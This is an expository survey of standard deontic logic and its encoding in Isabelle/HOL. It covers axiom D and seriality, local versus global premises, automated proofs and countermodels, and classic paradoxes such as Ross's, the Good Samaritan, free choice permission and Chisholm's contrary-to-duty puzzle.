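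Somebody who rejects necessitation, as von Wright did in 1951, therefore has no axiom to delete and has to change the definition of O. The revised clause that Hilpinen and McNamara describe, which requires at least one acceptable world, becomes

Oφ = λw. ((∃v. R w v) ∧ ∀v. (R w v ⟶ φ v)).

With this clause in place of the seriality axiom, D follows from the definitions alone.

Modus ponens is also a theorem of the embedding. In *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, Benzmüller (2025) derives it, along with three axioms that suffice for propositional logic, from the definitions of the lifted connectives. He can then hide these definitions from Sledgehammer, so that the provers have to work from the axioms and rules. In one test they proved φ → φ using two of the three axioms and modus ponens.

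### Axiom D and seriality

Seriality makes D valid and the converse also holds, so an encoding can assume either one and prove the other. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre assume seriality. Benzmüller, Farjami and colleagues (2020) assume D in the SDL file of *LogiKEy workbench*, a collection of Isabelle files, and prove that it corresponds to seriality.

To state the equivalence in full generality, replace the constant R by a variable and write O_R and P_R for the operators defined from it. The claim is then

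∀R. ((∀w. ∃v. R w v) ⟷ (∀φ. ⌊O_R φ → P_R φ⌋)),

where ⟷ is HOL's "if and only if". The first quantifier ranges over all relations between worlds and the quantifier ∀φ over all propositions. From left to right the proof is the one given above. From right to left, if some world has no acceptable worlds, everything is obligatory there and nothing is permitted, so D fails. Benzmüller, Claus and Sultana proved the equivalence in a single step with Metis, from nothing but the definitions of seriality and D.

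First-order logic can express the direction from seriality to D. R and φ can be left as unspecified symbols, since a proof that assumes nothing about them holds for all relations and propositions. The converse, from D to seriality, has "for every φ" in its premise, so it requires a variable over propositions.

The difference is slight for D, because the argument works with any single φ. It matters more for the principle Oφ → φ, which corresponds to reflexivity. If φ is true at every world, Oφ → φ is valid whatever R is, so deriving reflexivity requires a suitable φ. Given a world w, let φ be λv. R w v, the proposition true at exactly the worlds acceptable from w. Then Oφ is trivially true at w, so by the principle φ is also true at w, which means R w w. The same method shows that O(Oφ → φ) requires acceptable worlds to be acceptable from themselves.

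Metis also found the proof for reflexivity in one step, but automated provers are less successful when the right proposition is harder to guess. Benzmüller tried the Löb axiom from the logic of mathematical provability, which is O(Oφ → φ) → Oφ if we write O for its operator. The provers derived from it that no world is accessible from itself, but failed to derive that the relation is transitive, which also follows from the axiom.

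### Premises at one world and at all worlds

Applying the logic to a case means adding premises. The user has to decide whether to assert each one at every world or just at the actual world, since the English sentence is the same either way. To assert a premise globally, the user assumes ⌊φ⌋, which means that φ is true at every world. To assert it locally, the user introduces a constant for the actual world, which Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre call *aw*, and assumes φ *aw*.

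Suppose that you ought to return the car and do not return it. This is an ordinary violation and the two premises should be consistent. Whether they are depends on how one asserts them:

| The duty, Or | The fact, ¬r | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At *aw* | At *aw* | Consistent |
| At all worlds | At *aw* | Consistent |
| At *aw* | At all worlds | Contradiction |
| At all worlds | At all worlds | Contradiction |

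The borrowed-car story, with w₄ as the actual world, is a model for the first two rows. In the last two rows, seriality provides a world acceptable from *aw*. The duty makes r true at that world and the fact makes it false, so these rows are contradictory. Asserting at all worlds that you keep the car amounts to assuming that nobody could have complied, and SDL does not allow a duty that is violated at every world.

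A contradiction of this kind is easy to detect, because Nitpick finds no model of the premises and Sledgehammer can usually derive "False". Other mistakes leave the premises consistent. Suppose that, in your present situation, the car's tank happens to be empty if you return it, r → e. Asserting this at *aw* adds nothing to your duties, but if you assert it at all worlds, necessitation yields ⌊O(r → e)⌋. K and the duty to return the car then give Oe, so the tank ought to be empty. Neither tool would reveal the mistake, since the premises have a model and the conclusion follows from them.

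Global assertion suits statements that hold in every world under consideration, such as that someone who keeps the car past noon has not returned it by noon. Contingent facts should be asserted only at the actual world. Either choice can be right for a norm, but a norm asserted globally is also in force at the acceptable worlds, which implies that it ought to be in force.

### The first implementations

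Modal logicians had encoded most of SDL in Isabelle before anyone used it there for norms. SDL is the modal logic KD with its box read as "obligatory", and KD is one of the fifteen logics in the "modal cube", a diagram that orders logics by strength. Benzmüller, Claus and Sultana verified the whole cube in 2015. For each of its 25 inclusions, they first asserted something false, for example that every relation is serial, and used Nitpick to find a countermodel. The countermodel in this example has a single world, from which no world is acceptable, and it shows that KD is strictly stronger than K.

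Nitpick's answer is not a checked proof, so each countermodel was turned into a theorem that Isabelle could verify. Sometimes it was enough to state the number of worlds. The external prover LEO-II took 29 seconds to prove that on two worlds not every serial relation is reflexive, and Metis could not rebuild the proof. Another prover, CVC4, then suggested a proof line that used an earlier result. Where neither approach worked, writing the full relation from Nitpick's output into the theorem let Metis confirm it quickly. Isabelle checks the finished document in less than a minute on an ordinary computer of the time. An earlier verification with first-order provers had needed several days of computing, though its method was meant for a wider class of logics.

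SDL can also be automated without HOL. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) describes a translation of SDL into a description logic, a decidable language for knowledge bases, which the first-order prover Hyper could process. That translation happens before the prover starts, whereas in the shallow embedding the translation consists of definitions that the user can inspect, change and prove theorems about in the same system.

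HOL's generality seems to hinder automated reasoning only slightly for a logic this simple. In Benzmüller's 2025 tests on basic modal logic, with the kind of embedding described here, Sledgehammer proved 36 of 38 valid statements and Nitpick refuted all five invalid ones. With a deep embedding, Sledgehammer proved 33 of the valid statements. The statements were mostly textbook material, so the results are weak evidence of how the tools would perform on large bodies of norms.

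Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, wrote out SDL in Isabelle with an explicit obligation operator and tried it on the European Union's data protection law. They used four premises:

- Personal data must be processed lawfully.
- If they have been processed unlawfully, they must be erased.
- If they are processed lawfully, they must be kept.
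- Some data have been processed unlawfully.

They also added an unrelated sentence about killing the boss, to see whether anything followed about it. Nitpick found no model of the premises, and four outside provers derived "False". The provers then derived an obligation to erase the data, an obligation not to erase them and an obligation to kill the boss.

Benzmüller and Parent concluded that SDL is a poor choice for such cases. The first and last premises alone state a duty and its violation, as in the car example, and they contradict each other if the violation is asserted at all worlds. Asserting it at all worlds would be a mistake in the formalisation, so the result counts against SDL only if the contradiction remains when the violation holds at one world. Whether it remains depends on how one writes the conditional duties, a difficulty best known from Chisholm's puzzle.

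In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (2023), Parent and Benzmüller gave this weakness as one reason for not mechanising SDL again. The other was that "no new insights would be gained", since the work on the modal cube had already covered SDL.

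## Paradoxes of unconditional obligation and permission

Several theorems of SDL look false once ordinary sentences replace the letters. Deontic logicians call them paradoxes, although none is a contradiction within SDL. Some philosophers conclude SDL is the wrong logic of obligation. Others think the theorems are harmless, or that the translation from English is at fault. There are also opposite cases, in which an inference seems acceptable but is invalid in SDL, or a situation seems possible but is inconsistent with SDL.

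### Ross's paradox

The Danish philosopher Alf Ross published the oldest of these examples in 1941, ten years before von Wright's system. Suppose you ought to post a letter. According to SDL, it follows that you ought to post it or burn it. With m for "you post the letter" and b for "you burn the letter", the derivation is short:

1. m → (m ∨ b) is a tautology.
2. By RM, the rule that whatever an obligatory thing entails is also obligatory, Om → O(m ∨ b).

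If you post the letter at every acceptable world, then you post it or burn it at every acceptable world, even if you burn it at none of them.

Ross was attacking a method for deriving one command from another. Hansen explains in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* that the method compares descriptions of what would satisfy each command. "You post the letter" entails "you post the letter or burn it", so the command to post the letter yields a command to post it or burn it. You would then obey a command that follows from the original one by burning the letter. Under this method, every command yields others that even the worst behaviour satisfies, and it is hard to see how these commands could guide anyone.

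Defenders of RM answer that burning the letter fulfils O(m ∨ b) but still violates Om. Héctor-Neri Castañeda attributed the oddity to conversational practice, since nobody who knows that John ought to post the letter would say merely that he ought to post it or burn it. Von Wright called the theorem "odd" in 1967, but by 1983 he found it "not in the least paradoxical".

Hansen thinks the dispute would shrink if logicians agreed on what O means. On Kanger's reading, a duty is whatever is necessary for meeting all demands, so if posting the letter is necessary, posting or burning it is necessary too. This reading also explains an example by Ota Weinberger. If you ought to leave the window closed and play the piano, RM implies that you ought to play the piano, even though playing with the window open may be forbidden. On Kanger's reading, this means only that playing is necessary for meeting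 the demand, not that it is sufficient.

The drawback is that Oφ no longer implies that bringing about φ is a way of doing your duty. In English, "you ought to post it or burn it" suggests that either will do, and SDL's O does not capture that.

### The Good Samaritan

In Arthur Prior's 1958 example, someone has robbed Smith, and Jones ought to help Smith. Let r be "someone has robbed Smith" and h be "Jones helps Smith".

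1. O(h ∧ r), since Jones ought to help the robbed Smith.
2. (h ∧ r) → r is a tautology.
3. By RM, Or.

So it ought to be the case that someone has robbed Smith. If we add that robbing him is forbidden, Fr, the premises contradict each other by D. RM also has the unwelcome consequence that the prohibition on robbing Smith extends to helping him after a robbery, because h ∧ r entails r and Fr therefore implies F(h ∧ r). Medieval logicians used variants of this example against the principle behind RM, as Hilpinen (2019) describes in *On the Sick Father, the Repentant Sinner, and Other Problems*.

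The usual reply is that the first line is a mistranslation. The robbery is part of Jones's situation, not of what he ought to bring about, so the sentence should be translated as r ∧ Oh. Since h alone does not entail r, RM no longer yields Or. English grammar does not show whether a description belongs to the situation or to the duty. "You must use a clean knife" has the same form as "you must help a robbed man", but the cleanness is part of the duty, because if all the knives are dirty, you ought to wash one.

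This translation makes the premises consistent but does not describe the duty well. Robbery is forbidden, so nobody has robbed Smith at any acceptable world. Yet Oh is true only if Jones helps him at all of them, including those where Smith needs no help. The intended duty is that Jones ought to help Smith if someone has robbed him. Castañeda and James Tomberlin argued that the paradox is about conditional obligation, which would mean that RM is not at fault. But SDL then needs a satisfactory way to express conditional duties. It also needs one for Forrester's gentle murderer, who ought to kill gently if he kills at all.

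### The guard who ought to know

Lennart Åqvist's 1967 example makes the scope reply harder to give. In the version from *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones is the guard at a bank. Let r now be "someone is robbing the bank" and Kr be "Jones knows that r".

1. r, since a robbery is under way.
2. OKr, since the guard ought to know about it.
3. Kr → r, since nobody can know what is false.
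4. By RM, OKr → Or.
5. Or, from lines 2 and 4.

In the Samaritan case, one could move "and someone has robbed Smith" out of the scope of O. "Knows" is a single word, so one must first analyse knowledge into its components. Hilpinen treats knowledge as true belief and puts only the belief within the scope of O. The robbery is then a fact, and the guard ought to believe that it is happening.

Li turns this idea into a logic in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics*. Formulas are true or false at a pair of worlds: the world where the duty arises and the acceptable world being considered. An extra operator, "actually", refers back from the second world to the first. OKr is then true at w if r is true at w and Jones believes r at every world acceptable from w. OKr can therefore be true even when r is false at some acceptable worlds, so it does not imply Or.

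Li also wants to keep the principle OKφ → φ, by which nobody has a duty to know a falsehood. Adding it to SDL together with a standard logic of knowledge would imply that everyone knows everything they ought to know. In such a logic, whoever knows φ also knows that they know it, so Kφ and KKφ are equivalent, and so are OKφ and OKKφ. Substituting Kφ for φ in the principle gives OKKφ → Kφ, and hence OKφ → Kφ. In Li's logic the principle holds without this consequence.

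In Li's model of the bank, the one world acceptable from the actual one contains no robbery, but Jones, the guard, believes that there is one. He meets his obligation there by holding a false belief, which is a strange way for things to have to be. As with the Samaritan, the duty seems to depend on the robbery in a way that a set of acceptable worlds cannot express.

### Locating the principle by machine

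In the shallow embedding, ⌊Om → O(m ∨ b)⌋ is provable from the definitions for any R. The proof does not use seriality, so dropping D would not remove Ross's paradox. The same holds for the step from O(h ∧ r) to Or. The guard example needs one further assumption, Kr → r. Seriality is needed only when someone adds that the robbery is forbidden and derives a contradiction.

But SDL's definition of O validates K, necessitation and RM all at once, so it cannot show which of them is responsible. A weaker definition can. Neighbourhood semantics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a very general framework for such comparisons, does without an accessibility relation. Instead, a function N assigns to each world the propositions that are obligatory there. In HOL, N has the type *i* ⇒ (σ ⇒ *bool*), and the definition is

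Oφ = λw. N w φ.

Of the principles K, D, necessitation, RM and RE, only RE, the replacement of equivalents, remains valid. For a countermodel to Ross's inference, let m be the only obligatory proposition. If there is a world at which you burn the letter without posting it, m ∨ b is a different proposition from m, so it is not obligatory. The semantic form of RM is the condition that whenever a proposition is obligatory at a world, so is every proposition it entails. Adding this condition restores the derivations for the letter, the Samaritan and the guard, even though K and necessitation may still fail.

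A proof assistant can confirm all of this, but people still have to judge whether "you ought to post the letter or burn it" is absurd. In their work on teaching, Benzmüller and colleagues leave such questions to the student.

### The price of giving up RM

If RM is at fault, the obvious remedy is to reject or restrict it. Sven Danielsson proposed in 2005 that one may infer Oφ from O(φ ∧ ψ) only if ψ could be true without φ, and could also be false without φ. This blocks the usual proof of Ross's theorem, which rewrites m as (m ∨ b) ∧ m and drops the second conjunct. The first condition fails because you cannot post the letter without posting or burning it.

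Hansen showed that the paradox returns as soon as there is a second duty. Suppose you also ought to write the letter, c.

1. O(m ∧ c), by combining the two duties.
2. O((m ∨ b) ∧ ((m ∨ ¬b) ∧ c)), because m is equivalent to (m ∨ b) ∧ (m ∨ ¬b).
3. You could write the letter and neither post nor burn it, or you could do none of the three things. The second conjunct is true in the first case and false in the other, and m ∨ b is false in both.
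4. So the restriction allows the step to O(m ∨ b).

The restriction also blocks inferences that everyone wants. If stealing is forbidden, then stealing while being a reader of Proust should be forbidden too, but this no longer follows under Danielsson's rule. People who know that stealing is forbidden may then wonder, as Hansen puts it, whether an exception exists for readers of Proust. Danielsson (2008) concedes that not much remains of von Wright's 1951 logic without the principle that consequences of duties are duties. He suspects that this is why so many logicians have worked so hard to make Ross's theorem sound normal.

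Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter give a different counterexample to RM. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he accepts the invitation he will never write the review. It seems that he ought to accept and write, and also that he ought not to accept. RM and D together rule this out, because accepting and writing entails accepting. One reply is that the two judgements use different sets of worlds. The first counts his writing the review among the options, while the second takes his laziness as fixed. RM concerns a single set of acceptable worlds, so on this reply the example does not refute it, but the reply needs an account of when the set changes. Blumberg and Hawthorne (2023), in *Inheritance*, argue that one observation about "ought" is evidence against RM, that another strongly supports it, and that no existing theory resolves the tension.

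### Free choice permission

If a host tells you that you may have cake or fruit, you will conclude that you may have cake and that you may have fruit. With c for "you have cake" and f for "you have fruit", the inference is P(c ∨ f) → Pc ∧ Pf. SDL yields only the weaker P(c ∨ f) → Pc ∨ Pf. If you have fruit and no cake at every acceptable world, then P(c ∨ f) is true and Pc is false. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), which compares language models on logical reasoning tasks, classifies the inference as formally invalid but intuitively acceptable, and reports that there is no consensus on how to treat it.

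SDL becomes inconsistent if we add the principle P(φ ∨ ψ) → Pφ ∧ Pψ for all φ and ψ.

1. O⊤, by necessitation.
2. P⊤, from line 1 by D.
3. P(⊤ ∨ ⊥), because ⊤ ∨ ⊥ is equivalent to ⊤.
4. P⊥, by the new principle.
5. ¬P⊥, because ¬⊥ is a tautology, so O¬⊥ holds by necessitation.

Restricting the principle to sentences that could be true or false avoids this proof but does not help much. By RM for permission, Pc implies P(c ∨ ψ), and the new principle then gives Pψ, so permission to have cake would imply permission to burn down the house.

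A semantic explanation of the intuition treats the inference as valid and denies that everyday permission means truth at some acceptable world. Von Wright's strong permission behaves this way. But φ is equivalent to φ ∨ (φ ∧ ψ), so permission to have cake implies permission to have cake and leave without paying. This step uses only free choice and the replacement of equivalents, so it does not depend on RM.

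Blocking it requires distinguishing between sentences that are true at the same worlds, which the shallow embedding does not do. Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics draws this distinction by interpreting a sentence through the states that make it true. A state of your having cake makes "you have cake" true, and that state includes nothing about payment. The longer sentence, "you have cake, or you have cake and do not pay", also has truthmakers that include your failure to pay.

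The pragmatic explanation keeps SDL's P, so P(c ∨ f) means only that at least one of the two is permitted. It holds that listeners infer the rest from what the speaker chose to say. A host who meant to allow cake but not fruit could have said "you may have cake", which is shorter and more informative. The same goes for fruit. Listeners therefore rule out "only cake" and "only fruit", and conclude that both are permitted. Danny Fox developed a similar theory in 2007, but he placed the mechanism in grammar rather than conversation.

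Negation is good evidence for the pragmatic view. "You may not have cake or fruit" normally forbids both, and ¬P(c ∨ f) has exactly this consequence in SDL. If P(c ∨ f) meant Pc ∧ Pf, its negation would forbid at least one of them, but not necessarily both. The free choice inference also disappears when the host adds "but I forget which". However, it feels much more secure than ordinary conversational inferences, such as from "some guests left" to "not all did", and a pragmatic theory has to explain why. Maria Aloni's 2022 account combines the two approaches by building into the formal semantics listeners' tendency to ignore interpretations on which one of the alternatives corresponds to no possibility. It yields free choice for the plain sentence and a prohibition of both options for the negated one.

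### Conflicting duties

Suppose you promised Jones that you would meet him now, and promised Smith that you would not meet Jones. If promises create duties, you have both Oj and O¬j, where j is "you meet Jones". People do make incompatible promises, but D rules out the resulting conflict of duties. Benzmüller and colleagues point out that a logic for such conflicts makes Oj and O¬j consistent, while Oj and ¬Oj remain inconsistent. The second pair is a contradiction because it asserts and denies the same duty.

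Even without D, SDL makes everything obligatory whenever two duties conflict, a result called deontic explosion. For example, your two promises would oblige you to rob Smith. If Oj and O¬j are both true at w, then j must be both true and false at any world acceptable from w, so there is no such world and every duty holds trivially. The semantics can therefore represent a conflict only by an empty set of acceptable worlds, which is the same whichever duties conflict.

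Changing the definition of obligation can remove the explosion. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) reports an Isabelle test of the conditional version, where two conflicting duties hold under a possible condition. When obligation was defined by the best worlds that meet the condition, Isabelle proved that everything is obligatory under that condition. When it was defined by a rule from David Lewis that does not presuppose best worlds, Nitpick found a two-world countermodel.

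The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three responses to conflicts between unconditional duties. One is to deny that Oφ and Oψ together imply O(φ ∧ ψ). Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic, on which *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) builds, does this with the neighbourhood function N. It keeps the condition for RM and adds that the empty proposition, true at no world, is never obligatory. N may then contain both j and ¬j but not their conjunction, so the conflict does not make an arbitrary ψ obligatory. Ross's paradox still arises because the logic keeps RM.

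Lou Goble instead keeps the combination of duties and weakens RM. Another option is to change the logic of "not" so that a contradiction no longer entails everything. Logics of this kind are called paraconsistent, and their models include worlds at which both j and ¬j are true. *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) applies such logics to moral dilemmas. It finds that explosion returns if one defines prohibition with a negation that behaves classically, so the solution depends on which "not" occurs in "you ought not to meet Jones".

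These logics all block inferences that have nothing to do with the conflict. Suppose that, besides keeping the two promises, you ought to visit Tom, and you ought to hand him a letter if you visit him. Surely you then ought to hand him the letter, whatever happens with Jones. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the three strategies allows that conclusion.

Defenders of D say that SDL was never meant for duties of this kind. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross (not the author of the letter example) distinguished prima facie duties, which other duties can outweigh, from what one ought to do all things considered. If you have promised to meet someone for lunch and your child starts choking, you ought to rush the child to hospital. Keeping the appointment is then only a prima facie duty, so there is no conflict for SDL to represent. This reply works when one duty clearly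 outweighs the other. It is less convincing for two equally serious promises, and SDL cannot represent the weighing itself.

Adaptive logics instead suspend the principles of SDL only for duties that are in conflict, so you still have to hand Tom his letter. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) treats norms as rules that apply unless specified circumstances defeat them. It cites Plato's example of a borrowed weapon, which one ought to return unless its owner has gone mad. The drawback of both approaches is that a new premise can remove an old conclusion. If we learn that the owner has gone mad, we can no longer conclude that the weapon ought to be returned, whereas in SDL adding premises never removes a conclusion.

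## Chisholm's puzzle and duties that arise from a violation

You have no duty to return a borrowed weapon if its owner has gone mad. If the owner is sane and you keep the weapon, you still have the duty to return it, but you are violating it. You may also have acquired a new duty, such as a duty to apologise. A duty that applies when someone has violated another duty is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. Most rules about fines, compensation and apologies are of this kind.

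In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a simple case that SDL cannot express:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells his neighbours that he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

All four sentences can be true together, and none of them follows from the others. For example, someone who knows only that Jones ought to go and is not going cannot tell what he ought to say to his neighbours. A formalisation must therefore make the four formulas consistent and independent of one another.

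### Four renderings in SDL

Let g be "Jones goes" and t be "Jones tells his neighbours he is coming". The first sentence is Og and the fourth is ¬g. SDL has only one conditional, the arrow, so the only choice for the second and third sentences is whether O stands outside the conditional (wide scope, W) or inside it (narrow scope, N). This gives four renderings, and each fails to meet one of the two demands.

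| Rendering | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Failure | What follows about telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN | O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | Contradiction | Both Ot and O¬t |
| WW | O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | 1 implies 3 | Ot |
| NN | g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | 4 implies 2 | O¬t |
| NW | g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | 1 implies 3, and 4 implies 2 | Neither |

WN is closest to the English wording, and it leads to a contradiction in three steps:

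1. Ot, from Og and O(g → t) by K.
2. O¬t, from ¬g and ¬g → O¬t by modus ponens.
3. By D, Ot and O¬t cannot both be true.

All four premises are needed, since any three of them are consistent.

WW is consistent, but its sentences are not independent. The conditional ¬g → ¬t is false only if Jones stays at home and tells his neighbours that he is coming, so g entails it. By RM, Og then implies O(¬g → ¬t), so the third sentence follows from the first. Og implies O(¬g → t) in the same way, so in this rendering, if Jones ought to go, he also "ought to tell them if he does not go".

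In NN the problem comes from the conditional, not from obligation. A conditional with a false antecedent is true, so ¬g implies g → Ot, g → O¬t, and g → Oψ for any other ψ. NW has both redundancies because it combines the narrow-scope second sentence with the wide-scope third.

In course material from October 2026, Benzmüller and colleagues have students test these renderings in Isabelle. When the sentences are evaluated at a designated world, the results match the derivations above. WN is inconsistent, WW and NN have one redundancy each, and NW has two. The students also test whether the three norms imply that Jones stays at home. The norms do not imply this, and Nitpick finds a model with three worlds in which Jones goes and tells his neighbours in every world. A separate program draws this model as a labelled graph, because Nitpick's output is hard for beginners to read.

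### Asserting the violation at all worlds

These results depend on asserting "Jones does not go" only at the actual world. If a user instead asserts it at all worlds, as ⌊¬g⌋, it contradicts Og, because Jones would have to both go and stay at home at every acceptable world. All four renderings contain Og and ¬g, so they all become inconsistent. Keeping the borrowed car at all worlds contradicted the duty to return it in the same way.

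The mistake is easy to make because the notations for the two kinds of assertion differ by only one mark on the brackets in the 2019 Isabelle files of Benzmüller and colleagues. The mistake also hides the differences between the renderings, since Sledgehammer can then prove both that Jones ought to tell his neighbours and that he ought not to. A simple check is to run Nitpick on just the first and fourth sentences, which state a duty and its violation. If it finds no model that satisfies both, the conditionals are not the cause.

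If the norms are asserted at all worlds and the violation only at the actual world, the fourth sentence no longer implies the second, because Jones's staying at home in the actual world does not make g → Ot true at other worlds. NN then meets both demands. But it still yields O¬t at the actual world, and together with Og this gives O(g ∧ ¬t), so Jones ought to turn up unannounced. He does so at every acceptable world, and there he violates the duty to tell his neighbours, which now applies at those worlds too.

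The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses the same problem with the example of a promise. You ought to keep your promise, and if you do not keep it you ought to apologise. If you break it, many logics imply that you ought both to keep it and to apologise for not keeping it. Deontic logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. The conclusion is consistent but implausible as a description of your duties.

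The distinction between one world and all worlds also settles whether SDL is at fault in the data protection example that Benzmüller and Parent tested in it. Let l be "the data are processed lawfully" and e "the data are erased". If we write the duty to keep lawfully processed data as O(l → ¬e) and the duty to erase unlawfully processed data as ¬l → Oe, the premises have the form of WN. They are then contradictory even if the violation holds at only one world, so SDL is at fault with this formalization. When Benzmüller and Parent replaced SDL with Carmo and Jones's logic of conditional obligation, Nitpick found a model for the same premises.

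### Two kinds of detachment

Most logicians conclude that the arrow and a one-place O cannot express conditional duties. Write O(ψ/φ) for "ψ is obligatory given φ", leaving open for now what this means. The second and third sentences become O(t/g) and O(¬t/¬g). To learn from them what Jones ought to do, we need a rule that leads from a conditional duty to an unconditional one. There are two candidates:

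- Factual detachment: from φ and O(ψ/φ), infer Oψ.
- Deontic detachment: from Oφ and O(ψ/φ), infer Oψ.

Factual detachment is valid on the narrow-scope reading, where it is just modus ponens, and deontic detachment is valid on the wide-scope reading, where it follows by K. Accepting both without restriction brings back the contradiction in WN, however we interpret O(ψ/φ), because deontic detachment yields Ot from Og and O(t/g), while factual detachment yields O¬t from ¬g and O(¬t/¬g). According to Willer, in *Dynamic Thoughts on Ifs and Oughts*, the received wisdom is that we must choose between the two kinds of detachment.

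The case for factual detachment is that conditional duties are meant to guide people whose circumstances are not ideal. If you ought to apologise for breaking a promise, and you have broken one, then you ought to apologise. A conditional duty that never led to an actual duty would be hard to take seriously. On this view, the second sentence states what Jones ought to do if he goes, and since he is not going, it gives him no reason to announce a visit.

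Supporters of factual detachment usually analyse O(ψ/φ) as φ ⇒ Oψ, where ⇒ is a stronger conditional of the kind developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Roughly, φ ⇒ Oψ is true if Oψ is true at the φ-worlds most similar to the actual one. This removes the redundancy in NN, because the fact that Jones stays at home does not settle what his duties would be if he went. But the pragmatic oddity remains, since the analysis still yields both Og and O¬t. The second sentence also causes difficulty, because it puts "it ought to be that" in front of the whole conditional. If we therefore write it as O(g ⇒ t), the original contradiction returns, because Jones goes at every acceptable world, and if he goes he tells, so Ot is true again. James Tomberlin raised an objection of this kind in 1981.

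The case for deontic detachment is that people cannot escape a duty by violating it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, if Jones must go, and must tell his neighbours if he goes, then he must tell them. His failure to go does not cancel the first duty, so it should not cancel the duty derived from it. Supporters of this view usually treat O(ψ/φ) as a single two-place operator and interpret it by the best worlds where φ is true. In the best worlds overall, Jones goes and tells his neighbours, even if he stays at home in the actual world.

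A second argument for this side is that unlimited factual detachment leads to contradictions even when nobody has violated a duty, because two conditions may both be true and require opposite things. *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (Loewer and Belzer 1983) uses the Riggs case, in which a court had to decide whether a murderer could inherit under the victim's valid will. The will was a reason to allow the inheritance, and the murder was a reason to refuse it. If each fact detached a duty, the court would have been obliged to do both.

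But pure deontic detachment gives Jones bad advice. He is not going, yet he ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming, and if he does they will wait for him in vain. Supporters therefore often add a restricted form of factual detachment:

□φ ∧ O(ψ/φ) → Oψ.

Here □φ means that φ is settled, so that nobody can now change it. As long as Jones can still go, his plan to stay at home does not release him from his duty to tell his neighbours. Once he can no longer go, he ought not to tell them.

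Loewer and Belzer suggest the two camps describe different kinds of "ought". They compare a logic by Lewis, which validates deontic detachment, with one by Azizah al-Hibri, which validates factual detachment. In their view, Lewis's conditional duties are prima facie duties that further facts may defeat, while al-Hibri's are duties that someone actually has. They argue that neither logic solves the puzzle, which in their version is about Arabella instead of Jones. Lewis's logic cannot express what Arabella actually ought to do. In al-Hibri's, she never has a duty to call her grandmother, even while she can still make the visit she ought to make.

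Defeasible logics, in which a new premise can remove an old conclusion, offer another way to avoid the contradiction. In a 1998 system by Daniel Bonevac, both detachments hold by default, but factual detachment takes precedence when they clash. Jones then ought not to tell his neighbours, and the duty to tell them disappears. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) takes a related approach and writes norms as constraints that other conditions can pre-empt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Bonevac's solution confuses violation with defeat. An owner's madness defeats the duty to return a weapon, but nothing comparable has happened to Jones's duties, since he has only failed to do what he ought to do.

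Some theories avoid a primitive two-place operator. Rossi, Sprenger and a co-author (2025) keep a one-place "ought" and combine it with a conditional that has three truth values. The if-clause restricts the worlds that "ought" ranges over.

### The gentle murderer

In 1984 James Forrester published an example that needs only one conditional duty. Suppose that Doe ought not to kill his mother, that if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently, and that he does kill her. Let k be "Doe kills his mother" and q be "Doe kills his mother gently".

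1. O¬k, since Doe ought not to kill her.
2. O(q/k), since if he kills her, he ought to do so gently.
3. k, since he kills her.
4. Oq, from lines 2 and 3 by factual detachment.
5. q → k is a necessary truth, since to kill gently is to kill.
6. Ok, from lines 4 and 5 by RM.
7. Lines 1 and 6 contradict each other by D.

The argument uses factual detachment, RM and D, but not deontic detachment, so someone who solved Chisholm's puzzle by giving up deontic detachment still has to solve this one.

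One response is to blame RM, as many do for the Good Samaritan. Forrester's title, "Gentle Murder, or the Adverbial Samaritan", points to the similarity. The usual reply to the Samaritan puzzle moves the robbery out of the scope of O and leaves only the helping inside. This is harder in Forrester's case because "gently" is an adverb, not a sentence, so once the killing is moved out, nothing that propositional logic can represent is left inside.

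Rejecting RM blocks line 6 but leaves line 4, which is already suspicious because it gives Doe a duty to murder his mother gently. He ought not to kill her at all, so surely he ought not to kill her gently. But inferring O¬q from O¬k also requires RM, so without the rule we cannot derive this prohibition from line 1. Giving up RM thus removes the contradiction by dropping a prohibition that everyone accepts.

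The other response is to blame factual detachment. Supporters of factual detachment can reply that Jones ought to go only ideally, and that his actual duty depends on what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the same reply is hard to accept for murder. Doe's duty not to kill his mother is as actual as any duty, and he can still refrain. The mere fact that he is going to do something terrible and avoidable should not make another terrible and avoidable act obligatory. Restricted factual detachment handles this case better. While Doe can still refrain, it is not settled that he will kill his mother, so Oq does not follow.

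Restricting factual detachment therefore gives up less than rejecting RM. It leaves RM in place for other cases, and the conditional duty in line 2 stays true.

Anyone who encodes the example in HOL has to assert the killing, k, only at the actual world, since asserting it at all worlds would directly contradict O¬k. But they have to assert q → k at all worlds. If they assert it only at the actual world, RM does not apply and Nitpick can find a model of the premises. In such a model, Doe kills his mother gently at an acceptable world without killing her. No such world is possible, so the model does not show that the premises are consistent.

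### Solutions that add times or agents

If what matters is whether Jones can still go, it is natural to add time to the logic. O₁ then stands for what is obligatory while he can still go, and O₂ for what is obligatory once he cannot. O₁t and O₂¬t are consistent because they describe duties at different times. In Loewer and Belzer's system, the duty at any time is to bring about one of the best courses of history that are still possible. Both kinds of detachment then hold under restrictions. One restriction is that the condition must be "ethically sufficient", meaning roughly that no further fact could change the verdict. In the Riggs case, the validity of the will is not ethically sufficient, because the murder changes what the court ought to do.

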